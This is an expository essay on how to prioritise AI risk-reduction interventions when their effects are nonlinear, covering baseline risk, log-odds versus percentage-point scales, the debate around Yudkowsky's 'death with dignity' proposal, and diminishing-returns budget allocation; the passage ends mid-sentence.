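# Ranking AI risk-reduction interventions when their effects are nonlinear

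## What it means to rank interventions when their effects are nonlinear

An AI risk-reduction intervention is an action taken to lower the probability or severity of a catastrophe involving AI. Safety researchers, for example, look for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to notice when they do not. Deployment rules set conditions that a developer must meet before releasing a system. Slowing development gives everyone more time to prepare, and incident response limits the damage after something goes wrong.

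Governments, companies and charitable funders cannot carry out every intervention at once, so they have to decide which come first. They can rank interventions by how much risk each removes for its cost. This works well when effects are linear, meaning that twice the effort removes twice the risk whatever the circumstances, but nonlinear effects can change the ranking depending on how high the risk is, how much people have already spent, and which other measures are in force.

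### Baselines, response curves and regimes

A risk model is an explicit rule that turns assumptions about AI, its developers and society's defences into a probability of catastrophe. The rule can be very short. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one that multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 50%, the result is 10%.

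That 10% is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe without the intervention. A deployment rule that halves the chance of misuse would lower it to 5%, a reduction of five percentage points. If the capability were certain to exist, the baseline would be 20% and the same rule would remove ten points. The baseline also depends on what other people are already doing, so an estimate of an intervention's effect can go out of date when someone else acts.

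The response curve relates the effort that goes into an intervention to the risk it removes. Pharmacologists work with a close relative, the dose–response curve. One common form of it, the Hill model, gives the share of a drug's maximum effect at dose $D$ as

$$\frac{D^{\gamma}}{D_{50}^{\gamma} + D^{\gamma}}$$

where $D_{50}$ is the dose that produces half the maximum effect and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the curve bends into an S. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, ran simulations with $D_{50}=100$ and $\gamma=3$. On those values the first 70 units of the drug produce about 26% of the maximum effect, or 0.36 points per unit. The next 30 units produce another 24 points, about 0.8 per unit. The effect per unit over the whole dose so far is the average effect, and the effect of the next small unit is the marginal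 effect. A doctor at 70 units who went by the average would underrate the next 30 by more than half. Much further up the curve the mistake runs the other way, because the curve flattens and the average still includes the good early units.

A regime is a range of conditions within which an intervention's effect keeps roughly the same size and sign. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives a practical example by sorting risk situations by urgency and potential consequences. Where harm is urgent but each incident stays fairly local, it puts rapid response first, with incident reporting and coordination between platforms. Where harm is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, it prioritizes assessment before deployment and preparedness to intervene afterwards. Even if responders are equally competent in both situations, they can prevent less of the damage when harm is hard to reverse.

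### Ranked lists and their assumptions

Health economists call a ranked list of interventions a league table. The rule for using one, as *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* describes it, is to start with the intervention that buys health most cheaply and to work down until the money runs out. Carried over to risk, the rule is safe if the total reduction looks something like

$$\Delta R = e_1x_1 + e_2x_2 + \dots + e_nx_n$$

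where $x_i$ is spending on intervention $i$ and $e_i$ is a fixed number, the risk that each unit of spending removes. The planner ranks by $e$. Effects are then proportional to effort, since $e_i$ stays the same however large $x_i$ becomes. They do not depend on the baseline, which appears nowhere on the right-hand side. And they add up, since spending on one intervention leaves the $e$ of every other one alone. A planner who believed the formula literally would pour the whole budget into the top intervention until there was no more of it to buy.

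Saturation and thresholds can both keep an intervention's effect from being proportional to the effort put into it. With saturation, additional effort achieves less and less. The first outside team that attacks a new AI model in search of flaws will probably find the glaring ones, and the tenth may find very little. At a threshold, a small further change produces a large change in outcome. An inspection scheme that covers nine of ten large data centres might achieve almost nothing if a developer who wants to evade it can move to the tenth, in which case nearly all the benefit comes from covering the last centre.

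The effects of interventions don't simply add up when the interventions interact. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked people to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, all of which humanity has to survive. Suppose the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, which makes 1.6% overall. Raising the 40% to 80% lifts the overall chance to 3.2%, while raising the 4% to just 9% lifts it to 3.6%. On average, participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the catastrophe they were least likely to survive. These numbers are extreme, though, and in a discussion of the study Elga agreed that the effect is modest once each survival probability is above 90%. With 90% and 99%, a small gain against the worse risk raises overall survival only about 10% more than the same gain against the other. Someone who thinks each risk is small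 can therefore add up reductions across risks without much error from this interaction.

An effect can also change sign. Slowing one cautious developer could lower the risk if its rivals slow down too, but raise it if a less careful rival takes the lead.

*Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa* (Chiu, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) shows how much these failures can affect a real list, using an existing, well-calibrated model of HIV transmission in the country. It ranks 16 interventions, each at several levels of coverage, in two ways. The first is an ordinary league table, which compares every intervention with the existing programme. The second adds the most cost-effective option to the baseline, reruns the model to choose the next, and repeats this until no options remain. The two methods produced broadly similar orders, but among interventions with a positive net cost, the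 cost per life-year saved was on average 437% higher under the stepwise method, because it does not credit an intervention with life-years that earlier ones already save.

A few interventions did fall a long way. One mass-media campaign ranked just behind condoms and male circumcision in the ordinary table. In the stepwise ranking, its first increase in coverage cost $36 per life-year and its last cost $749, by which time it had dropped to seventh. The cost rose partly because the campaign itself saturated and partly because drug treatment expanded in between, leaving fewer infections to prevent. The order at the top was stable, but this offers little reassurance because the team could only check it by running a calibrated epidemic model repeatedly.

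### Two measures that change places

A ranking can reverse even when everyone agrees on how each intervention works. Suppose measure A removes 30% of whatever risk is present, as a monitoring system might if it caught three in ten dangerous actions from any source. Measure B costs the same but removes a fixed 5 percentage points of risk, perhaps by closing one route to catastrophe, such as the theft of a certain model.

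| Baseline risk | A removes | B removes | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | 5 points | B |
| 16.7% | 5 points | 5 points | equal |
| 30% | 9 points | 5 points | A |
| 50% | 15 points | 5 points | A |

A and B are equally effective at a baseline of about 16.7%, where 30% of the baseline equals 5 points. Two advisers who agree on how A and B work will therefore give opposite advice if one believes the baseline is 10% and the other believes it is 50%. The effects of the two measures also can't simply be added. At a baseline of 20%, A alone removes 6 points and B alone removes 5, but together they remove 9.5, because A would have prevented 30% of the thefts that B prevents.

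Doctors face the same problem when they decide which patients to treat. Wang and colleagues describe how researchers plot the risk without treatment against the risk with it. Medicine usually assumes that treatment cuts risk by a constant proportion, as A does, which gives a straight line through zero and means that the patients in most danger gain most. If A also added 3 percentage points of risk, the line would no longer pass through zero. A would then remove 12 points at a baseline of 50%, make no difference at 10%, and increase risk below that. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* notes that even a small harm from treatment can make the net proportional benefit differ between low-risk and high-risk patients. Wang and colleagues prefer a curve on which the treatment's effect is constant in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and people at moderate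 risk gain most.

Nobody knows which of these shapes fits the main AI interventions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of 272 experts, who estimated over several anonymous rounds the probability that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world with "pragmatic" mitigations. The largest percentage-point drops were mostly in risks with high baselines. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the estimate for competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to race, fell from 16.6% to 7%. These drops are nearly equal in percentage points, but the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half and the one for dangerous capabilities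 by less than half.

Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for the larger drops: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a higher number may have more room to fall. They cannot distinguish between these reasons with their study design. They also did not specify the mitigations in any detail, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

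### Three questions inside "which is best?"

Someone asking which intervention is best may want to know where the next unit of effort should go, which whole programme to adopt, or which set of programmes to run together. If effects are linear, a single ranking answers all three questions. If they are nonlinear, the answers can differ, as an invented example shows. In this example, the first $10 million of safety research removes 2 points of risk, and each further $10 million removes half a point. An inspection scheme removes nothing until it has $50 million, at which point it removes 6 points. For simplicity, the effects of the two programmes add.

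A foundation with $10 million to give should fund research, because that amount would achieve nothing in the inspection scheme. A legislature that can fund only one programme, at $50 million, should choose inspections, which remove 6 points, compared with 4 for research. A government with $60 million should pay for the full inspection scheme and the first slice of research, which together remove 8 points. If its budget shrank to $40 million, it should spend all of it on research.

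Surveys of experts can blur these questions. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, respondents rated a sub-area's importance by whether resolving its core challenges, and implementing the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, so the ratings concern a finished programme. The survey also covered tractability, which helps, but a funder with one grant to make still has to work out what that grant would change. For choosing a set of interventions, Elga and his co-authors suggest that decision makers compare complete budgets, each with an estimate of the total risk it removes, instead of using a list of single options.

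### How people build AI risk models today

All of these calculations need a risk model, and risk models for AI are still at an early stage. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as two linked tasks, building scenarios that lead step by step from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. Modellers build the scenarios using methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and an event tree works forwards from a first mishap. Modellers get their estimates mostly by asking experts. They may then run thousands of random trials over the experts' ranges (Monte Carlo simulation) or link the variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each probability depends on the states of the variables that feed into it.

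There is no agreement on what good practice looks like. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. The paper also finds problems with every kind of available data. Benchmarks show whether a capability exists, but not how often anyone will use it to do harm. Incident records are incomplete and rarely make clear what the AI contributed. Expert judgement is slow and costly to collect, prone to bias, and dependent on benchmarks and incident records.

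The evidence needed to rank interventions is thinnest on whether they work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the evidence on how well frontier AI controls work "severely limited", since many controls are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. It also warns that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to allocate resources.

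Models rarely account for interactions between parameters because there are so many to estimate, with 45 pairwise correlations for just ten parameters. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Most models also assume that attackers and defenders do not change their behavior. Nobody can check forecasts of catastrophe against a record of past catastrophes, the way insurers check flood models against past floods.

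Modellers fill the gaps with each other's judgements. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) takes its reference probability of catastrophe, 75%, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause lowers that probability to 40%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also takes a 40% target from the AI Futures Project and applies it to a pause. It acknowledges that the group gave the number for a different situation, one with safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and describes its own calibration as an illustrative scenario. If the two models agreed about the value of a pause, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it looked, because both are calibrated to numbers from the same group.

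Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could differ widely on expected damage and still rank three interventions the same way, which may be all that a decision maker needs. But models with baselines of 10% and 50% would rank measures A and B in opposite orders. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, moving the 75% up or down changes the risk levels but not the main comparisons. However, the calculation holds constant the pause's proportional cut in hazard, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, so the pause behaves like A by construction. If the model also contained a measure like B, which takes a fixed amount off the hazard, the choice of 75% could affect the order.

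## Percentage points, relative risk and log-odds

Measures A and B changed places because A removes a constant share of the risk and B removes a constant number of percentage points. An effect can also be constant in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.25, or one to four. *What are we modeling* (2025), a set of statistics slides, lists all three scales among the standard measures of effect. If an intervention lowers a risk from $r_0$ to $r_1$, they are

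$$\text{risk difference} = r_0 - r_1 \qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{r_1}{r_0} \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{r_1/(1-r_1)}{r_0/(1-r_0)}$$

Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the two ratios, so that successive effects add instead of multiplying. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and a change of one bit of log-odds halves the odds of catastrophe, which is the same as doubling the odds of survival.

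Here are three invented projects, each aimed at a different risk.

| Project | Risk before | Risk after | Points removed | Share of risk removed | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 40% | 10 | 20% | 0.58 bits |
| Q | 4% | 1% | 3 | 75% | 2.04 bits |
| R | 98% | 90% | 8 | 8% | 2.44 bits |

P has the largest effect in percentage points, Q in relative risk and R in log-odds. R ranks first in log-odds because it multiplies the chance of avoiding the bad outcome by five, from 2% to 10%, although a 90% risk remains.

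The scales rank the projects differently here only because the projects start from different baselines. If all three started from the same one, the project that left the lowest risk would rank first on every scale. The choice of scale also matters when someone measures an effect at one baseline and assumes that it carries over to another. Suppose three measures each lower a risk from 50% to 40%, one by subtracting 10 percentage points, one by removing a fifth of the risk and one by cutting the odds by a third. A trial at a 50% baseline would show the same effect for all three. At a baseline of 90%, however, they would remove 10, 18 and about 4 points, and at 10% they would remove 10, 2 and about 3.

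### The logistic success curve

Let $p$ be humanity's chance of survival, which is one minus the baseline risk, and let $z$ be its log-odds, now with natural logarithms:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{or, turned round,}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A graph of $p$ against $z$ is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. People who write about AI risk call it the logistic success curve. To find its slope, write $z$ as $\ln p - \ln(1-p)$ and differentiate:

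$$\frac{dz}{dp} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \qquad\text{so}\qquad dp = p(1-p)\,dz$$

A small shift in log-odds changes the probability of survival, $p$, by about $p(1-p)$ times the shift. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The same small shift therefore raises the probability of survival about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Doubling the odds is a larger shift, but the pattern is similar.

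| Chance of survival before | After doubling the odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |

Doubling the odds adds the most, 17.2 points, for someone who starts at about 41% and ends at about 59%, because that step crosses the steepest part of the curve. At the bottom of the table, doubling the odds nearly halves the risk, from 10% to 5.3%. A constant shift in log-odds therefore works much like measure A when catastrophe is unlikely, but it multiplies the small chance of survival when survival is unlikely.

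### Yudkowsky's proposal

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that people working on AI risk should measure their progress in log-odds of humanity's survival. He thought the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would still leave it at 0% after rounding, and that people find it hard to keep working for a gain they can't see. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity in log-odds. On this measure, a project that raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% gains one bit, almost the same as a project that raises it from 1% to 2%.

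*MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* explains the proposal as a change of goal. Humanity either survives the century or doesn't, so someone who cares only about that may see no difference between one hopeless plan and another. The new goal is to increase the log-odds of survival, which plans can do to different degrees.

Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage a kind of wishful thinking. A person whose plans all look hopeless may assume that some difficulty will go away, since everyone is doomed otherwise, then do the same with the next. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each 10% likely to be true, is planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of existing. A scale that gives credit for small improvements in the likely world makes this less tempting.

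The date led some readers to ask whether he meant it. Jeffrey Ladish, who replied in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), had heard him say much the same on other days and thought most of it was serious.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's empirical claims but liked the unit. He imagined a major research success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. In log-odds, this lowers the risk by 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky, so they roughly agree on how much the research helps, even though they disagree about how likely catastrophe was to begin with. In relative risk, they would seem to disagree badly about its value, because Christiano's estimate halves while Yudkowsky's falls by about a hundredth.

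Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Learning one digit provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, whether the lock has three dials or ten. The comparison works well while a correct guess is still unlikely, because each digit learned multiplies the chance of success by ten and the odds by nearly the same factor, adding a nearly constant amount to the log-odds. It fails at the last digit, which takes the chance from 10% to certainty and the log-odds to infinity.

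### Why the shift might be constant

Christiano's example assumes that two people with very different baselines would agree on the number of bits. Thomas Kwa, in a reply to him, gave an argument for why they might. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold $T$. Nobody knows in advance what the quality will be, but it follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one, with mean $\mu$ and spread $s$. Research raises the mean. The chance of success is then

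$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu-T)/s}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = \frac{\mu - T}{s}$$

Work that raises the mean by $\delta$ adds $\delta/s$ to the log-odds of success, regardless of the threshold $T$. If the spread $s$ is 10 units, an optimist who puts the threshold at the mean estimates a 50% chance of success, and a pessimist who puts it 46 units higher estimates a 1% chance. Raising the mean by about 7 units doubles the odds for both.

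The argument is valid, but each of its premises could fail.

The logistic model treats success as one quantity passing one threshold, but Ladish thinks any workable plan probably needs several things to go right. Suppose survival needs both a technical solution and good enough regulation, that the two are independent, and that the chance of getting the regulation stays at 10%. Doubling the odds of a technical solution from a 1% starting point adds about one bit to the log-odds of survival. From a 50% starting point, it adds 0.44 bits, because overall survival rises only from 5% to 6.7%, and from 90% it adds 0.08 bits. The same shift in the log-odds of a technical solution can therefore change the log-odds of survival by very different amounts, depending on the starting point. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies also changes the shape of the curve, unless the logistic spread already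 includes it.

There is little reason to choose the logistic distribution in particular. Statisticians use the same construction, a hidden quantity and a fixed threshold, to interpret logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *Logistic regression is not fucked* notes that the theoretical case for preferring a logistic distribution to a normal one is unclear, but that the two curves are so similar after rescaling that the choice seldom matters in practice. This doesn't hold in the tails, where Yudkowsky places humanity. The next table shows how the amount of work that raises a 50% chance to 66.7% would change other baseline chances under three distributions. One of these, the Cauchy distribution, is a bell curve with very heavy tails, so extreme results are fairly common.

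| Chance before | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.02% |
| 10% | 19.7% | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 95.7% | 94.7% | 91.5% |

When the starting chance of survival is 10%, the normal and logistic columns are close. At 0.01%, the same work multiplies that chance by five if quality is normally distributed and by two if it is logistic. Under the Cauchy distribution the chance barely changes, because success from so far back would be almost entirely due to luck. A pessimist should therefore think that ordinary work adds more bits than Kwa's argument implies if they expect thin tails, but hardly any if they expect heavy tails. Nobody has a record of past attempts to align very powerful AI systems from which to estimate the distribution's shape.

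Kwa also assumes that research changes the mean but not the spread. *Logistic regression is not fucked* discusses the related worry that the spread in a regression may differ from case to case. If research outcomes are twice as variable in one regime as in another, the same improvement in average quality adds half as much to the log-odds in the more variable regime. Some projects, such as a fund for unconventional ideas, may increase the spread on purpose, producing more brilliant work and more useless work. Increasing the spread from 10 to 12 in Kwa's formula would raise a 1% chance of success to 2.1% but lower a 90% chance to 86%.

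Finally, the gain is constant per unit of research quality, and spending on research can saturate.

### Probability still decides the outcome

A person who wants humanity to survive should care about the probability of survival, and maximizing expected log-odds can give a different answer when the result of an action is uncertain. One commenter compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that leads to either 0.1% or 1% with equal probability. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone maximizing expected log-odds would turn it down. For the same reason, they might refuse to learn whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%, even though knowing could only help them plan, because learning it lowers the expected log-odds. Above 50%, the log-odds function curves the other way, and the same person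 would accept some gambles that reduce the overall chance of survival.

Yudkowsky replied that log-odds are a guide for the short run. A gambler who expects many more bets should risk only part of his money on each one, and should refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything and a 49% chance of ruin. Similarly, people at the bottom of the curve who expect more chances to improve the odds, but no chance of a large one-off gain in probability, should try to increase their log-odds until they are out of the flat part. Over the long run, they should maximize probability. His critic answered that anyone who expected a long series of such gains should raise their estimate of survival now. That seems right, and it makes log-odds more useful as a unit of measurement than as a goal. Another commenter noted that people measure their wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally.

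Whether log-odds are used only as a unit of measurement or also as the goal matters most when a planner is unsure how bad things are. Suppose a planner is 90% confident that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% and gives the remaining 10% to a world where it is 50%. One project doubles the odds of survival in the bleak world and does nothing in the hopeful one. Another raises the odds by a tenth in the hopeful world and does nothing in the bleak one. The first adds 0.9 bits on average, about 65 times as many as the second, but it adds only 0.09 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while the second adds 0.24. Maximising average log-odds values a bit equally in every world and so ignores the reason to favour worlds near even odds, where a bit adds the most to the chance of survival. A planner who averages over worlds should therefore average probabilities.

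Ladish's slogan comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game, the "outs", and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish accepted the goal of maximizing log-odds and thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's, but he found Yudkowsky's name for it depressing. However, the card player maximizes the probability of winning by concentrating on situations where a good move can change the result, and a log-odds goal discourages that habit.

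Several people who commented on Ladish's essay thought the slogan was risky. A card player can often list every out, but nobody can do that for AI. Someone who stakes everything on the one out they can see may close off others without noticing, and one commenter pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. These are good reasons to be cautious about drastic plans, but they don't count against the calculation above, where the planner gave the hopeful world only its 10% weight and didn't assume it was real.

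Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about how AI development might go, rejects the bleak baseline. He gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the community working on the problem barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He finds it plausible that aligning systems of roughly human ability will be easy, or that it will be extremely hard. If it is easy, well-behaved systems could outnumber dangerous ones and help contain them. He concludes that events could go many different ways, and that extra effort is most valuable in such a situation.

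The slope of the curve supports Karnofsky if he is right about the baseline. A small shift in log-odds raises the chance of survival about nine times as much from a baseline of 10% as from 1%, though only a little over a third as much as from even odds. His case for the baseline is weaker. He calls his picture vague, says that others may fairly find it wishful, and relies partly on the view that people who are certain of doom carry the burden of proof.

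### When the baseline can change the order

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky could disagree about the baseline and still rank interventions identically. Suppose intervention $i$ adds a fixed amount $a_i$ to the log-odds whatever the baseline. The chance of survival becomes

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z+a_i)}}$$

which rises with $a_i$ at every value of $z$. The intervention with the largest shift therefore comes first everywhere. If one measure doubles the odds of survival and another raises them by half, the first wins by 2.0% to 1.5% from a baseline of 1%, by 66.7% to 60% from 50%, and by 94.7% to 93.1% from 90%. The baseline changes how much is at stake, and so whether the money would do more good on a different problem altogether. It can also affect when to work hardest. Yudkowsky says that he pushed himself most when he thought survival was near 50%, because the curve was steeper there.

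This result compares effects, so it settles the order for measures that cost the same. When costs differ and the steps are large, the ranking by points gained per dollar can still depend on the baseline. The measure that doubles the odds gains 2.0 times as many points as the other at a baseline of 1%, but only 1.5 times as many at 90%. If it cost 1.8 times as much, it would gain more points per dollar than the other at 1% but fewer at 90%. For small steps, the baseline doesn't affect the ranking, because $p(1-p)$ multiplies every gain equally and cancels out.

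Two measures that each remove a constant share of the risk keep their order at every baseline, just as two measures with constant effects in log-odds do. The order of A and B changes with the baseline, and neither has a constant effect in log-odds. As the baseline risk rises from 10% to 50%, A's shift grows from 0.56 to 0.89 bits, while B's shrinks from 1.08 to 0.29 bits.

A change of regime can therefore reverse a ranking of equally costly measures only if it changes their log-odds shifts. Karnofsky's disagreement with the most pessimistic camp is partly about those shifts. He describes people who think that almost nothing matters except buying time for a miracle and supporting exceptionally brilliant researchers. He thinks security work, monitoring, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators all help too. If alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough that nobody has made,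 a good reputation with regulators might add almost nothing to the log-odds of survival. If known methods would work and developers need only be persuaded or required to use them, that reputation could add more than another theorist would.

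## Diminishing returns

An intervention has diminishing returns when each further unit of effort removes less risk than the one before. Three response curves with this property are common, and they differ in how fast the marginal effect falls. The last three columns of the table give the marginal effect as a percentage of its value at 10 units of spending. In the table, the exponential curve's marginal effect halves every 10 units.

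| Curve | Risk removed by $x$ units | Marginal effect | At 20 units | At 40 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $\eta = 0.375$ | $kx^{1-\eta}$ | $(1-\eta)kx^{-\eta}$ | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Logarithmic | $k\ln(x/x_0)$ | $k/x$ | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Exponential saturation | $M(1-e^{-x/c})$ | $(M/c)e^{-x/c}$ | 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% |

On the logarithmic curve, every doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. On the exponential curve, each unit of spending removes a constant share of what the programme could still remove, up to a ceiling of $M$. A planner who had only seen spending rise from 10 units to 20 couldn't tell the two curves apart, but by 80 units their marginal effects differ by a factor of 16. The logarithmic and power-law curves have no ceiling, but no programme can remove more risk than there is, so these curves can hold only over a limited range.

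Funders use these curves. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, and that in 2021 it modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell with a power law and $\eta = 0.375$.

### Dividing a budget between two programmes

Suppose Programme A removes $4(1-e^{-x/10})$ percentage points of risk, Programme B removes $6(1-e^{-x/60})$, and their effects add. A approaches its limit of 4 points faster than B approaches its limit of 6.

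A budget of 20 units reduces risk by 3.5 points if spent entirely on A and by 1.7 points if spent entirely on B. With 100 units, the reductions are 4.0 points for A and 4.9 for B. B becomes the better choice above about 66 units.

A planner with 100 units who puts them all into B makes a poor bargain, however. The last unit in B removes about 0.019 points, and the first unit in A would remove 0.38, twenty times as much. The planner should keep moving money from B to A until the marginal effects are equal:

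$$0.4\,e^{-a/10} = 0.1\,e^{-b/60} \qquad\text{with}\qquad a + b = 100$$

This gives about 26 units to A and 74 to B, which remove 3.71 and 4.25 points, or about 8.0 in all. An even split would remove 7.4. The planner doesn't need to know the curves exactly, because giving A anything from 20 to 35 units comes within about 0.1 points of the best split.

The rule also gives an order of spending. A's marginal effect starts at 0.4 and B's at 0.1, so the first 14 units should all go to A, and after that spending on both should increase together. If other funders had already put 30 units into A, its marginal effect would have dropped to 0.02, and the next unit should go to B. Chiu and colleagues used the same logic to rank South African HIV programmes, one block of coverage at a time.

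The shape of the curve affects how far a planner should concentrate the money. Suppose one programme has twice the $k$ of another, so that it removes twice as much risk at every level of spending. If returns are logarithmic, the planner equalises marginal effects by giving it twice as much money. If they follow a power law with $\eta = 0.375$, it should get 6.3 times as much, because marginal effects fall more slowly and the better programme can absorb more money before its marginal effect drops to the other's level.

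### Problems of unknown difficulty

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a theoretical reason to expect logarithmic returns from research. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a difficulty $D$, and that researchers solve it completely once they have spent $D$ and not at all before. In hindsight the returns are a single step, but nobody knows beforehand where the step is, so the expected returns form a smooth curve.

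Cotton-Barratt is interested in problems where people don't know even the order of magnitude of $D$. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range should hold more than 30% of the probability. Such beliefs are widely spread on a logarithmic scale and nowhere very far from flat, so he approximates them with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of difficulty the same probability. If $D$ lies somewhere between $x$ and $y$, the chance of success by the time researchers have spent $z$ is

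$$P(z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)} \qquad\text{with marginal effect}\qquad \frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/x)}$$

Suppose that solving a problem will take between $1 million and $10 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds 7.5. An extra million dollars adds 1.1 points after $10 million has been spent, but only 0.011 points after $1 billion.

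These chances are estimated before work begins. Once researchers have spent $z$ and failed, they know that $D$ is larger than $z$, and the chance of success from the next unit becomes $1/(z\ln(y/z))$. In the example, the next million has a 1.4% chance of success after $10 million of failure and a 0.043% chance after $1 billion. The drop is 33-fold instead of a hundredfold because a planner who still trusts the $10 billion upper limit thinks the answer must be fairly close. This conclusion depends heavily on the upper limit, and as Cotton-Barratt notes, some problems are impossible.

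Cotton-Barratt argues that the returns to a research field, which contains many problems, should be roughly logarithmic in hindsight too. The argument assumes that the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones, and that researchers start with the easiest. Each tenfold increase in spending then lets them solve a similar number of problems and brings a similar benefit.

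Returns depart somewhat from the logarithmic pattern if people work on all of a field's problems at once. In one simulation, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total spending rises from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

The argument also requires that no single discovery be much more valuable than the next best, which may not be true in AI alignment. If one conceptual breakthrough would bring most of the benefit, the field behaves like a single problem of unknown difficulty. Expected returns are still logarithmic in that case, but researchers could work for years without seeing any benefit.

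Evidence from other fields loosely fits this pattern. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, as would happen if returns were logarithmic. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with its square root in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is an uncertain proxy for progress, but if it is a fair one, returns in a young field such as AI safety may diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

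### When returns rise first

Early units of effort can also achieve less than later ones. A team studying the inner workings of AI models may need several specialists and a lot of computing time before it produces anything. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a predictable one that requires 1,000 units of resources. Nobody can finish the project with less than 1,000, even if the uncertain task turns out to be easy, so the first few doublings of a small budget achieve nothing.

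Suppose that Programme B has a fixed cost of 30 units and follows its old curve after that. A planner with less than about 55 units should now put everything into A. Just above that level, the planner should give about 15 units to A and about 40 to B, although 30 of those 40 only cover B's fixed cost. A slightly larger budget can therefore reduce A's funding by almost three-quarters.

A planner who equalises marginal effects will miss the better plan. When all the money is in A, the first unit moved to B removes no risk, so the planner would leave it in A. To find the better plan, the planner has to compare the total risk removed with and without B.

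### Limits on total spending

The size of the budget depends on what a catastrophe would cost as well as on how well prevention works. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, studied this for a firm protecting its data. Without further security, an attack succeeds with probability $v$, and $L$ is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. Spending $z$ lowers the probability of a breach from $v$ to $S(z)$. The firm chooses $z$ to maximise

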